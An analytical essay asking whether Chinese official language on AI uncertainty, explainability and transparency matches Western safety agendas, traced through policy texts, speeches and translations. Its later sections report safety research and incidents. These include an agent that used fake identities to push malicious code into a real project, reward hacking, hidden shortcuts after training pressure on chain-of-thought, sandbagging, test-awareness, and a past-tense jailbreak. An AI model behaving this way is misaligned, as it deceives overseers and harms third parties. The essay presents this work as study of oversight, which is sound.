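# Do China's concerns about AI uncertainty, explainability and transparency converge with Western safety agendas?

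## What is being compared, and what would count as convergence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. Since its national AI development plan of 2017, the Chinese government has described AI as uncertain, hard to explain and in need of transparency and control. Western governments, companies and researchers describe frontier models, the general-purpose systems among the most capable today, in much the same words. This similar wording may not reflect similar worries, and even similar worries may not lead to similar action.

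The answer has practical consequences because the United States and China build the most advanced systems. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that binding agreements between them are probably out of reach for now, but that each can make its own systems safer and share some methods of testing for dangerous abilities. On this view, each side needs to see that the other understands the risk, even if it doesn't trust the other's intentions. That understanding usually becomes clear once officials discuss the risk in detail. Without seeing it, leaders on each side will assume that the other has dropped all caution to win.

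Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks Western observers have been too quick to see agreement. In December 2024, leading Chinese AI companies signed a safety pledge that included "red-teaming", which means trying to provoke a model into harmful output. Some Western analysts took the pledge as a sign of consensus on catastrophic risks. Colville points to a Chinese standard issued three months later, which calls for developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of 31 risks. The standard is good evidence that "red-teaming" in China covers censorship, but weaker evidence that it covers nothing else. Colville accepts that some of the 31 risks match international ones.

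### Why neural networks are hard to predict and explain

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and another programmer can read them to find out why the program did what it did. Nobody writes the rules of a modern AI model; developers instead feed examples to a neural network, which is made of simple calculating units connected in layers. When the network's output is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units.

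What a trained model has learned is spread across billions or trillions of numbers. Researchers can read every number but often can't trace how an input led to an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, calls this the "black box" problem. It adds that the techniques for looking inside models rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them badly.

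Prediction is also hard because training rewards something measurable, such as guessing the next word of a text, which only partly overlaps with what developers want, such as accurate and useful answers. Developers add safeguards, but these may fail on inputs unlike those used in training. For example, researchers have bypassed them by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Testing before release catches some failures but cannot cover every use. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, so a test may not reveal a dangerous ability.

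Chinese experts give nearly the same diagnosis. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the Chinese standards committee TC260, links the opaque reasoning of deep learning (the training method just described) to outputs that are hard to predict and faults that are hard to correct or attribute to anyone. The two sides therefore have little to dispute about the engineering. But "uncertainty" can also mean that nobody knows how widespread use of AI will affect employment, public opinion or war. No advance in reading neural networks would remove that uncertainty, and a text about one kind is poor evidence of concern about the other.

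### A refused loan

Explainability here means giving a reason that the person affected can understand. For example, if a bank's neural network turns down a loan application and the applicant asks why, the bank might reply that her debts were too high for her income.

A researcher might ask which calculations inside the network turned the applicant's figures into a refusal. This is a question of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The financial regulator may instead want the bank's training data, test results and error rates for different groups of customers. Handing these over is transparency, which always concerns what someone discloses and to whom.

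A bank can provide any one of these without the others. Its stated reason may be correct even if nobody at the bank knows how the network works. The reason may also be a plausible story made up afterwards, which is hard to check without some knowledge of the mechanism. A regulator could receive every weight in the model and still not know why this applicant was rejected.

The EU's highest court ruled on a similar case, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit too weak. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation clear enough to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A firm that considers part of the information a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests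 (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). If the score had come from a large neural network, neither the explanation nor the review would have produced a reliable account of the mechanism, because researchers cannot yet write one.

### Who speaks for China, and with what authority

The Chinese Communist Party's leadership sets the direction for the rest of the state. A leader's speech or a party decision imposes no duties on companies, but officials and executives study it to predict what the ministries will do next. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, considered the call significant but could not establish which risks the party had in mind.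 General Secretary Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 is more informative. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that outsiders had previously seen only summaries of Xi's most substantial speeches on AI.

The Foreign Ministry speaks to other governments. In September 2026 its spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). This was a diplomatic position and did not specify what developers should test.

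Binding rules come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet and AI. Providers must file a model with the CAC before they can legally launch it.

TC260, the standards committee quoted above, works under the CAC's guidance. It released the third version of its safety framework on 14 September 2026, after drafting it with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is voluntary. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares the previous version to the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, but says China is likely to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Four months after the first edition, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content,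 were in force by October 2025. But the 2025 framework covered nearly thirty risks, and most of the binding rules up to then had been driven by control of politically sensitive content. China may therefore take a long time to regulate some of the risks on TC260's list, or never do so.

The state-linked institutes include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI, which are state-backed research laboratories, and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA grew out of work by internationally connected Chinese experts who, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), wanted a body that could join global discussions of frontier risks and still fit China's domestic politics. The institutes' papers are not binding, but they may matter more than a Western reader would guess, because academics tend to fill the government's advisory committees in China, while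 company executives have less say than in the United States.

Ideas can also move up from ministries to the top leadership. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry asked, in a non-binding document, that AI remain "always under human control". Xi adopted almost the same words two years later in the Global AI Governance Initiative, and TC260 repeats them in the 2026 framework.

### Anquan and "controllable"

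The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All Anquan Is the Same"), explains the distinction this obscures. In engineering, safety is about whether a system harms the people and things around it, while security is about whether attackers or other threats can harm the system. A self-driving car has a safety problem if it fails to recognise a pedestrian in bad light, and a security problem if a hacker can steer it. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress national security and crime, but the usual Chinese translation of both names is the same. Zhao, of Wuhan University, wants engineers to use *anbao* (安保) rather than *anquan* for security.

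Official use extends *anquan* further, to political stability and the control of information. TC260's 2026 framework even lists foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips as an *anquan* risk, whereas no Western government would classify its own export controls as an AI safety issue.

"Controllable" (可控) is just as ambiguous. Arcesati notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. According to Sheehan, party leaders called for years for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" in contexts that suggested they meant national security and sovereign control rather than how the systems behaved. A data centre full of Chinese-made chips would be controllable in that sense even if the model running on it ignored a shutdown command. The narrower, technical sense now appears in official texts as well, so readers can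 tell which sense is meant only from context. The 2026 framework, for example, discusses reports of models that resisted shutdown and treats these as a challenge to "controllability".

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure such differences. They collected EU, US and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and calculated which words appear within 15 words of "safety" or *anquan* more often than chance would predict. The most strongly associated word was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. They conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name.

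The study gives a reason to check definitions, but its data are too limited to prove that those definitions cannot converge. In the study's tables, "robustness" falls inside only 15 of the overlapping 15-word windows in the US texts, which is what a single occurrence would produce. "Health" ranks where it does at least partly because of a stock phrase in the EU's AI Act, "health, safety and fundamental rights". In the Chinese texts, "evaluation" scores almost as high as "stability" (0.226 against 0.242).

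### Which West

Guo and Zhang's results, for what they are worth, separate Brussels from Washington as clearly as either from Beijing. "The West" is shorthand for several actors who often disagree:

- The US federal government relies largely on executive orders and voluntary guidance.
- US states pass laws of their own, among them California's SB 53 on the transparency of frontier developers.
- The EU has the AI Act, with a code of practice for the most capable models.
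- The UK has no comparable statute, but its AI Security Institute tests frontier models.
- Frontier laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write their own safety frameworks.
- Safety researchers, in universities and nonprofits as well as in the laboratories, produced many of the concepts that the others use.

The last group is only partly Western. China, but not the United States, is listed among the countries that nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Two of the report's senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A Chinese position may therefore match that of the researchers or the EU and still be far from the White House's.

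### Five levels of convergence

Two sides can converge in several ways, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another. It helps to separate five levels.

1. Shared words. China's Foreign Ministry speaks of AI "getting out of control", and Bengio and colleagues have a chapter on "loss of control".
2. Shared meanings. TC260's drafters and Bengio and colleagues both trace the difficulty of explaining outputs to the workings of deep learning.
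3. Shared tests. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations use methods in common with American and British ones.
4. Similar legal duties. An example would be a law on each side that makes developers test for the same danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, before they release a model.
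5. Joint commitments. China, the United States and the EU all signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in November 2023.

Convergence does not have to proceed through these levels in order. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues in ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) that the two countries could run joint research, report incidents to each other and test models together without any shared law, much as the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety. That would be convergence on the third level, and perhaps the fifth, but not the fourth.

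Each level also requires different evidence. A speech is enough to establish shared words, but shared meanings require definitions and context, and shared tests require published methods and results. Shared legal duties require the rule itself and some sign that officials enforce it. Even a signature should be interpreted with care. The Bletchley Declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Sheehan points out that China had another motive for attending, the fear of being shut out when other countries write the rules.

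## What has the Chinese government said about uncertainty, explainability and transparency?

The State Council, China's cabinet, used all three words in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017. The plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and mostly covers research, industry and training specialists. A paragraph on risk follows others on AI's role in international competition, economic growth and public services. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the risk paragraph begins, "The uncertainties in the development of AI create new challenges."

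The State Council's examples are changes in employment, effects on legal and social theories, violations of privacy, and challenges to international relations. It also expected far-reaching effects on government, economic security and social stability. The uncertainty (不确定性) here is about what AI will do to society, not about faults in a model. In equally broad terms, the State Council called for foreseeing the risks, guiding development and keeping AI "safe, reliable, and controllable".

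One paragraph earlier, the State Council also described social stability as a benefit of AI. It expected AI to detect changes in group psychology in time for the authorities to react. It therefore saw AI as both a means of keeping order and a possible threat to it.

### Tests for uncertainty and interpretability

In a later, more technical passage of the plan, the State Council wanted a standing system for evaluating AI research and development, with tests and indicators for "complexity, risk, uncertainty, interpretability, potential economic impact" and other issues. A shared test platform would support the certification of AI products. Because it is listed with complexity and interpretability, "uncertainty" most likely means that a system's behaviour is hard to foresee, although the inclusion of economic impact leaves some doubt. This passage is the plan's best evidence of concern about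 AI systems themselves.

The plan's list of research topics uses "uncertainty" in a third sense. It includes "reasoning and decision-making under uncertainty", a standard name for problems in which a machine has to act on incomplete information. Simply counting uses of the word would therefore combine three different meanings.

The State Council also made interpretability a research goal. It wanted new machine-learning methods that would produce AI "with high interpretative and strong generalization capabilities", meaning AI whose results people can explain and that can handle unfamiliar cases. The State Council thus treated opacity partly as a scientific problem that research funding could help to solve.

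The State Council's plan applies transparency to regulation, calling for an "open and transparent AI supervision system". Under this system, regulators would hold designers accountable and monitor how people use AI products. They would almost certainly need information from developers to do this, but the plan does not specify what developers should disclose.

English readers' understanding of the plan also depends on how translators render *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. Wei Dai, commenting on fortyeridania's LessWrong post *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), objected that the published translation always used "security" in this part of the plan. Dai's version calls for an "AI safety supervision and evaluation system" and keeps "security" for national security and cybersecurity. The Chinese allows both translations, but Dai's suggests product testing while the published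 one suggests intelligence work.

A more obscure phrase is "robot alienation" (机器人异化), which the State Council listed among the major problems that countries should study together. Dai explained that 异化 usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation, and guessed that the drafters might have meant robots developing alien values. Another reader relayed a suggestion that it meant people losing their jobs to robots. If Dai guessed correctly, the State Council was already thinking about misaligned machines in 2017, but the phrase is too unclear to prove it.

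### The ethics texts

The office responsible for carrying out the plan set up an expert committee on AI governance, which published eight principles on 17 June 2019. According to the introduction to the Chinese text, the committee first invited suggestions online and held repeated expert discussions. Under the fifth principle, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), AI systems should "continuously improve transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability". Transparency (透明性) was now expected of AI systems as well as of their regulators.

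The heading of that principle is 安全可控 ("secure/safe and controllable"). The committee evidently regarded transparency and explainability as parts of controllability or ways of achieving it. This matters for interpreting later speeches, in which officials often use the heading alone.

The committee did not define either word. It added that systems should gradually become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy, but did not specify who would audit or supervise them. Under the sixth principle, on shared responsibility, the public has a right to know and should be notified of possible risks and effects. The word "uncertainty" does not appear, although the last principle calls for continued research into the potential risks of more advanced AI.

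Chinese policy texts use one word, 可解释性, for both "explainability" and "interpretability", and translators have switched between the two. A change from one English word to the other is therefore not evidence that Chinese officials have moved from wanting reasons for users to wanting research into how a model works. Readers can tell which they want only from the context.

The same committee published *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* on 25 September 2021 (English version in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents). Article 12 repeats most of the 2019 list and adds several items, including "understandability" and, more importantly, a call for systems to be "predictable". The norms never mention uncertainty, but in asking for systems whose behaviour people can foresee, the committee asked for the opposite of technical uncertainty.

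Article 16 says suppliers should clearly tell users that a product uses AI and what it can and cannot do, and give them a simple way to leave the AI mode. This is more concrete than article 12 because it specifies what suppliers should disclose and to whom. But the applicant who was refused a loan would learn only that the bank had used AI, not why it had turned her down.

Another article gives people the right to stop an AI system at any time. In AGORA's copy, which reproduces a third party's translation, the aim is to keep AI under "meaningful human control", a phrase common in Western debates about autonomous weapons. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, has "under human control", which is closer to the Chinese. Someone reading AGORA's copy might think that China and the West agree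 on a Western concept that the translator in fact added. CSET also notes that the committee did not specify how the norms would be enforced or any punishment for breaking them.

In November 2022 the Foreign Ministry submitted a paper on AI ethics to a Geneva meeting of the states that have joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty restricts particular types of arms, but the paper covers AI in general. AGORA's copy of the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) contains nearly the same list as article 12, including transparency, explainability and "predictable". The committee had asked developers to discipline themselves, whereas the Foreign Ministry wanted governments to "require" these things of them. It also warned against the premature use of technologies that might have serious consequences.

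The fears behind the paper were again mostly social. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, told the meeting that AI had brought "uncertainty that may give rise to multiple global challenges", according to Xinhua (2022). *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (China Justice Observer) summarises the paper and lists damage to human dignity and equality, discrimination, the disruption of legal systems, and effects on government, defence and social stability. Explainable algorithms would help with only some of these. For example, an explanation can expose a discriminatory decision, but it cannot stop a terrorist group from misusing a model that works well.

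The ethics texts of 2019, 2021 and 2022 do not amount to three separate judgements that opacity is dangerous, because each set of drafters largely reused the previous list. The repetition does show that "transparency" and "explainability" had become accepted official terms, and that the Foreign Ministry was willing to urge them on other governments.

### From ethics to diplomacy

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for accountability, as did Guterres (2023) in *Secretary-General Urges Security Council to Ensure Transparency, Accountability, Oversight*, but Zhang mentioned neither transparency nor explainability. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) spoke of "many uncertainties" in the development and application of AI, and of the need to stop it becoming "a runaway wild horse".

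Zhang did not explain what was uncertain, but the proposed remedies included risk warnings, evaluation throughout a system's life and the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". A stop button helps when a machine behaves unexpectedly but does nothing about unemployment, so Zhang was probably thinking at least partly of how AI systems behave, along with misuse by terrorists and the military dangers that had brought the subject to the Council. Because a stop button works even if nobody understands the machine, an official can care a great deal about control and have little to say about explanation.

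Much of the rest of the speech was about relations between states. Zhang accused "a certain developed country", clearly the United States, of building exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technological development. This complaint appears in some form in nearly all the later diplomatic texts.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) three months later, on 20 October. It warns of "unpredictable risks" and asks developers to "improve the explainability and predictability of AI". The Chinese text uses two unrelated expressions here, although the English makes predictability look like the remedy for unpredictable risks. The risks are 难以预知, hard to know in advance, while developers should improve 可预测性, the predictability of the AI itself. The first expression belongs to a general unease about the future, which the ministry had already shown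 in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) with its concern about "unforeseeable security challenges". The second comes from the engineering list of 2021.

The Initiative omits the word "transparency" but keeps most of the other 2019 wording. It says developers should build AI that is auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy (可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖), the same four adjectives that the expert committee had used. They describe what an overseer can do with a system, whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

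Explainability takes up half a sentence in the Initiative's eleven points. The document also covers respect for national sovereignty, equal rights to develop AI, open-source technology, opposition to technological monopolies and a greater role for developing countries. These proposals make up much of its diplomatic content and are the points that most directly concern the United States, whose export controls were cutting China off from advanced chips. China still considered the document important in November 2025, when it submitted the same text again to a UN commission on science and technology (China, 2025).

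The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance*, from July 2024, does not use the words "uncertainty", "explainability" or "transparency" (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024). It describes "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics", and calls for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored and traced". These are three of the four adjectives that once accompanied explainability. The declaration's safety section begins with data security and privacy, then covers hacking, disinformation and crime. It proposes human supervision, ethical review and tests graded by risk as remedies. It also proposes public consultation and surveys to involve the public in decisions about AI, a form of openness that does not depend on seeing inside a model.

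A year later, transparency and explainability appeared again in the Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Point 10 calls for more investment in research and development, and efforts to "enhance the interpretability, transparency, and safety of AI". The mention of research suggests that the drafters meant interpretability in the scientific sense, as the State Council had in 2017. The plan does not specify what developers should make transparent, or to whom. Point 8 also uses "transparent" to describe the process of setting international standards, much as the State Council had once used it to describe supervision.

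The Action Plan does not use the word "uncertainty". It refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and mostly covers infrastructure, data, energy, industry and help for developing countries. Chinese academics have been more willing to connect uncertainty with opacity. *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (2025), a commentary from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns of "significant uncertainty" and gives the black box problem as a leading example of the technology's inherent risks. This is close to Western technical writing, but Fudan does not speak for the government.

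### Do officials avoid these words in speeches?

The ethics texts suggest that written documents on ethics or technology tend to mention explainability and transparency, while leaders and diplomats tend to talk about security and control. On two occasions, the government released a document at the same event where a senior official spoke, which allows a fairer comparison than using a speech and a document from different years.

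In Geneva in 2022, the ministry's paper mentioned transparency and explainability, while in the passages Xinhua reported from his speech, Ambassador Li called for AI to be "safe, reliable, controllable". In Shanghai in 2025, the Action Plan mentioned interpretability and transparency. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang told the conference that AI should be "harnessed and controlled by humanity", according to a summary in Geopolitechs (2025). Both cases fit the pattern of documents using technical terms and speeches emphasising control, but the comparisons rely on press reports of the speeches, which may have left out technical terms.

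Two months after the Shanghai conference, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu addressed the Security Council. The ministry's account, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), is also a summary. It mentions a "bottom line" of "peaceful utilization and security and controllability" but does not use the words "uncertainty", "explainability" or "transparency".

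Sun Xiaobo (2026), the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, said in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, delivered in Xi'an on 21 August, that countries should "ensure that AI is secure and controllable". Sun cited Xi Jinping's July speech on keeping AI under human control and noted that some models are said to be capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The full speech, which the ministry published, does not contain the words "uncertainty", "explainability" or "transparency". Its safety passage is mainly about what AI can do and who might abuse it. A call for safeguards a month later by the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, fits the same pattern, although one quoted remark adds little evidence.

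| Date | Text or speech | Uncertainty | Explainability | Transparency | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council plan | Yes, in three senses | Yes | Of supervision | Effects on society, with some attention to system behaviour |
| June 2019 | Governance principles | No | Yes | Of AI systems | Ethics and control of AI systems |
| September 2021 | Ethical norms | No, but asks for "predictable" AI | Yes | Of AI systems | Ethics, users' rights and human control |
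| November 2022 | Foreign Ministry ethics paper | In the ambassador's speech | Yes | Of algorithms | Effects on society |
| July 2023 | Zhang at the Security Council | Yes | No | No | Control, misuse and relations between states |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | "Unpredictable risks" | Yes | No | Relations between states, with some attention to system behaviour |
| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | No | No | No | Data security, misuse and access to AI |
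| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | No | Yes | Of AI and of standards | Development and access to AI |
| September 2025 | Ma at the Security Council (summary) | No | No | No | Peaceful use and access to AI |
| August 2026 | Sun in Xi'an | No | No | No | Misuse and dangerous capabilities |

The pattern holds fairly well for explainability and transparency, but not for uncertainty. The word "uncertainty" does not appear in the 2019 principles or the 2021 norms, but Li Song and Zhang Jun both used it in speeches. This makes sense if they mostly meant uncertainty about the future, which a diplomat can raise with any audience, whereas discussing explainability requires some knowledge of how neural networks work.

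The documents and speeches also do not divide as neatly as the pattern implies. The Shanghai Declaration is a formal document and contains none of the three words. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, a speech to another UN meeting the day after the Security Council debate, Ma (2025) did not mention controllability either. Ma talked about sovereign equality, the role of the UN and the AI divide between rich and poor countries. Ma did not use the word "risk", and brought up national security only to say that other countries stretch the concept too far. The obvious explanation is that Ma was speaking at the launch of a UN dialogue in which China was seeking the support of developing countries.

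China also kept explainability in its stated position after 2023 rather than replacing it with control. The 2025 Action Plan, which is more recent than Zhang's speech, uses both technical words again. The Foreign Ministry's list of positions, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, also includes the 2022 ethics paper, the Initiative and the Action Plan. The differences between documents and speeches are probably due more to length and audience than to any change of policy.

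The two vocabularies overlap. The expert committee put transparency and explainability under the heading "secure and controllable" in 2019, and the Chinese text of the Action Plan includes 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") among its guiding principles as well as interpretability in point 10. An official who uses only the phrase "secure and controllable" may mean everything the committee listed under it, or only political and supply-chain control. It is unclear from Sun's speech which meaning was intended. Sun referred the audience to China's rules on generative AI, its AI Safety Governance Framework and the AI legislation now in preparation for details of how the country is making AI "safe, secure and controllable".

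## Do Western safety programmes mean the same by these three words?

Chinese officials have mostly used "uncertainty" for what AI may do to jobs, governments and relations between states. Western researchers worry about these effects too, but usually discuss them separately from doubts about the technology itself. Bengio and colleagues, for example, discuss employment under "systemic risks", noting that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for lost ones. They discuss unreliable or uncontrolled AI under "malfunctions". A laboratory about to release a model faces the narrower question of whether its tests can show what the model will do once people are using it.

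### What tests leave uncertain

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, often make a model look more useful than it is, because real work is messier than a test. Tests can also miss dangerous abilities.

One reason is that testers have to draw out a model's best performance, for example by giving it tools, rewording the instructions or allowing more attempts. If they do this badly, they measure the limits of their own methods rather than those of the model. Anthropic acknowledged in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) that it lacked "high confidence" in this part of its sabotage tests. A model may also perform badly on purpose. Google considered that possibility in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026)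 when it assessed whether the model could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

Red-teaming is more flexible than a benchmark because people can adapt their attacks to the model. However, the results depend on who is on the team, their instructions, how many rounds of attack they try and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn against treating a red team's failure to find problems as evidence of low risk, especially when the team had limited access or resources.

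As a result, developers now often report what they could not rule out. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google as saying it could not rule out that the model, without its safeguards, was approaching the ability to give significant help with cyberattacks. This uncertainty is about a named ability, and the developer responds to it with extra protection. Among the early Chinese texts, the State Council's 2017 call for tests of "uncertainty" comes closest, but it did not name any dangerous ability to test for.

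Knowing a model's capabilities is not enough to predict what it will do. In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI with access to the real internet. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes the most severe case. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote early on that causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". It later used several fake identities to try to persuade the person running a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The agent wavered in its reasoning over whether the project was simulated, but continued after concluding that it was real.

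According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the institute said it had never seen such risks appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The agent's behaviour was the opposite of what its first statement suggested.

### Looking inside the model

In frontier safety work, explanations are usually for developers or inspectors who suspect that a model is misbehaving, not for a bank customer whose loan application was rejected. These explanations must stay accurate even if the model has learned to produce misleading answers, so safety researchers put more weight on interpretability than on explanations for users.

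When a network processes a text or an image, each of its units produces a number called an activation. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something a person would recognise, and call these patterns features. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these to pick out faces or objects. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so researchers have to find them after training.

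A common tool for this is the probe, a small classifier that reads activations. To build one for deception, researchers might run a model on many honest and dishonest answers, record the activations, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. It can then flag similar activations during ordinary use. But the probe shows only that the network contains the information, and the model may not have used it to reach its answer. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

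Companies already use such tools. Goodfire, an interpretability company, sells a product that monitors AI agents with small classifiers of this kind, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), which notes that the signal they pick up would be harder for a model to fake than its outward behaviour. Google also includes probes among the safeguards on Gemini 4 Argon, as Mowshowitz reports. Probes are useful detectors, but they don't fully explain a model's decisions. A probe might show that the bank's model had registered the applicant's age, but not whether her age affected the decision.

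### Why written reasoning is only partial evidence

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK institute and elsewhere, argues for using chains of thought as safety evidence. Its argument is that training usually rewards only the final answer, so the steps may contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. A second AI system can read the steps and flag anything suspicious.

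OpenAI researchers had already tried this while training a frontier model. *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) reports that an older model, GPT-4o, was very effective at catching "reward hacking". Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. The frontier model often wrote out its plan to cheat.

But the same opaque network writes both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning may not fully explain how the network reached the answer. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe models trained on questions that contained a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was A. The training rewarded the hinted answer even when it was wrong. The models learned to choose that answer and wrote arguments for it that didn't mention the hint. When the researchers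 first taught models to mention such hints, the models still learned to follow them, but almost always said so. How much the reasoning reveals therefore depends partly on how developers have trained the model.

Google found that training can also make reasoning less revealing. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Gemini training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

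*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage of Google's safety report which shows that the 61% measures how often hacking-related terms appeared in the model's reasoning. Over the same run, signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. If those signs track the true number of shortcuts, the silent ones roughly quadrupled, while the ones the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. An overseer who counted those terms would have thought the problem had more than halved when it was growing.

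Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But the run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold for Gemini itself.

Reasoning can also become misleading without a direct penalty, so a developer could avoid Google's mistake and still end up with reasoning it shouldn't trust. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models with a more ordinary penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. With that penalty, a model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described solving the problem properly.

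Anthropic several times made an error similar to Google's. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such errors make the evidence about current models harder to interpret, because deliberate misbehaviour may look accidental if the model's written reasoning hides the intention. The critique concedes that Anthropic did not rely much on its models' written reasoning when it argued that they were acceptably safe.

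Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for UK AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected. The institute uses "monitorability" to cover more than written reasoning. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

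This is close to what Chinese drafters meant when they asked for AI that is auditable, supervisable and traceable. The institute has gone further by measuring how well overseers can keep track of what a system does.

### Transparency of what, and to whom?

Western researchers don't use these words consistently either. When Google urges other companies to preserve "reasoning transparency", it means keeping a model's written reasoning readable and informative. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) uses "transparent" in the same sense, and argues that readable reasoning will help researchers study more powerful systems and investigate incidents. A Chinese translator could reasonably translate "transparency" here with the word for interpretability.

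More often, transparency means that a developer discloses something. What the public learns depends on the form the disclosure takes.

Developers write model documentation to tell users and customers what a model is for, roughly what data it was trained on, and where it tends to fail. Gemini 4 Argon's 14-page model card is one example. Developers do not always publish this documentation on time. In 2025, Google released a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model itself, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

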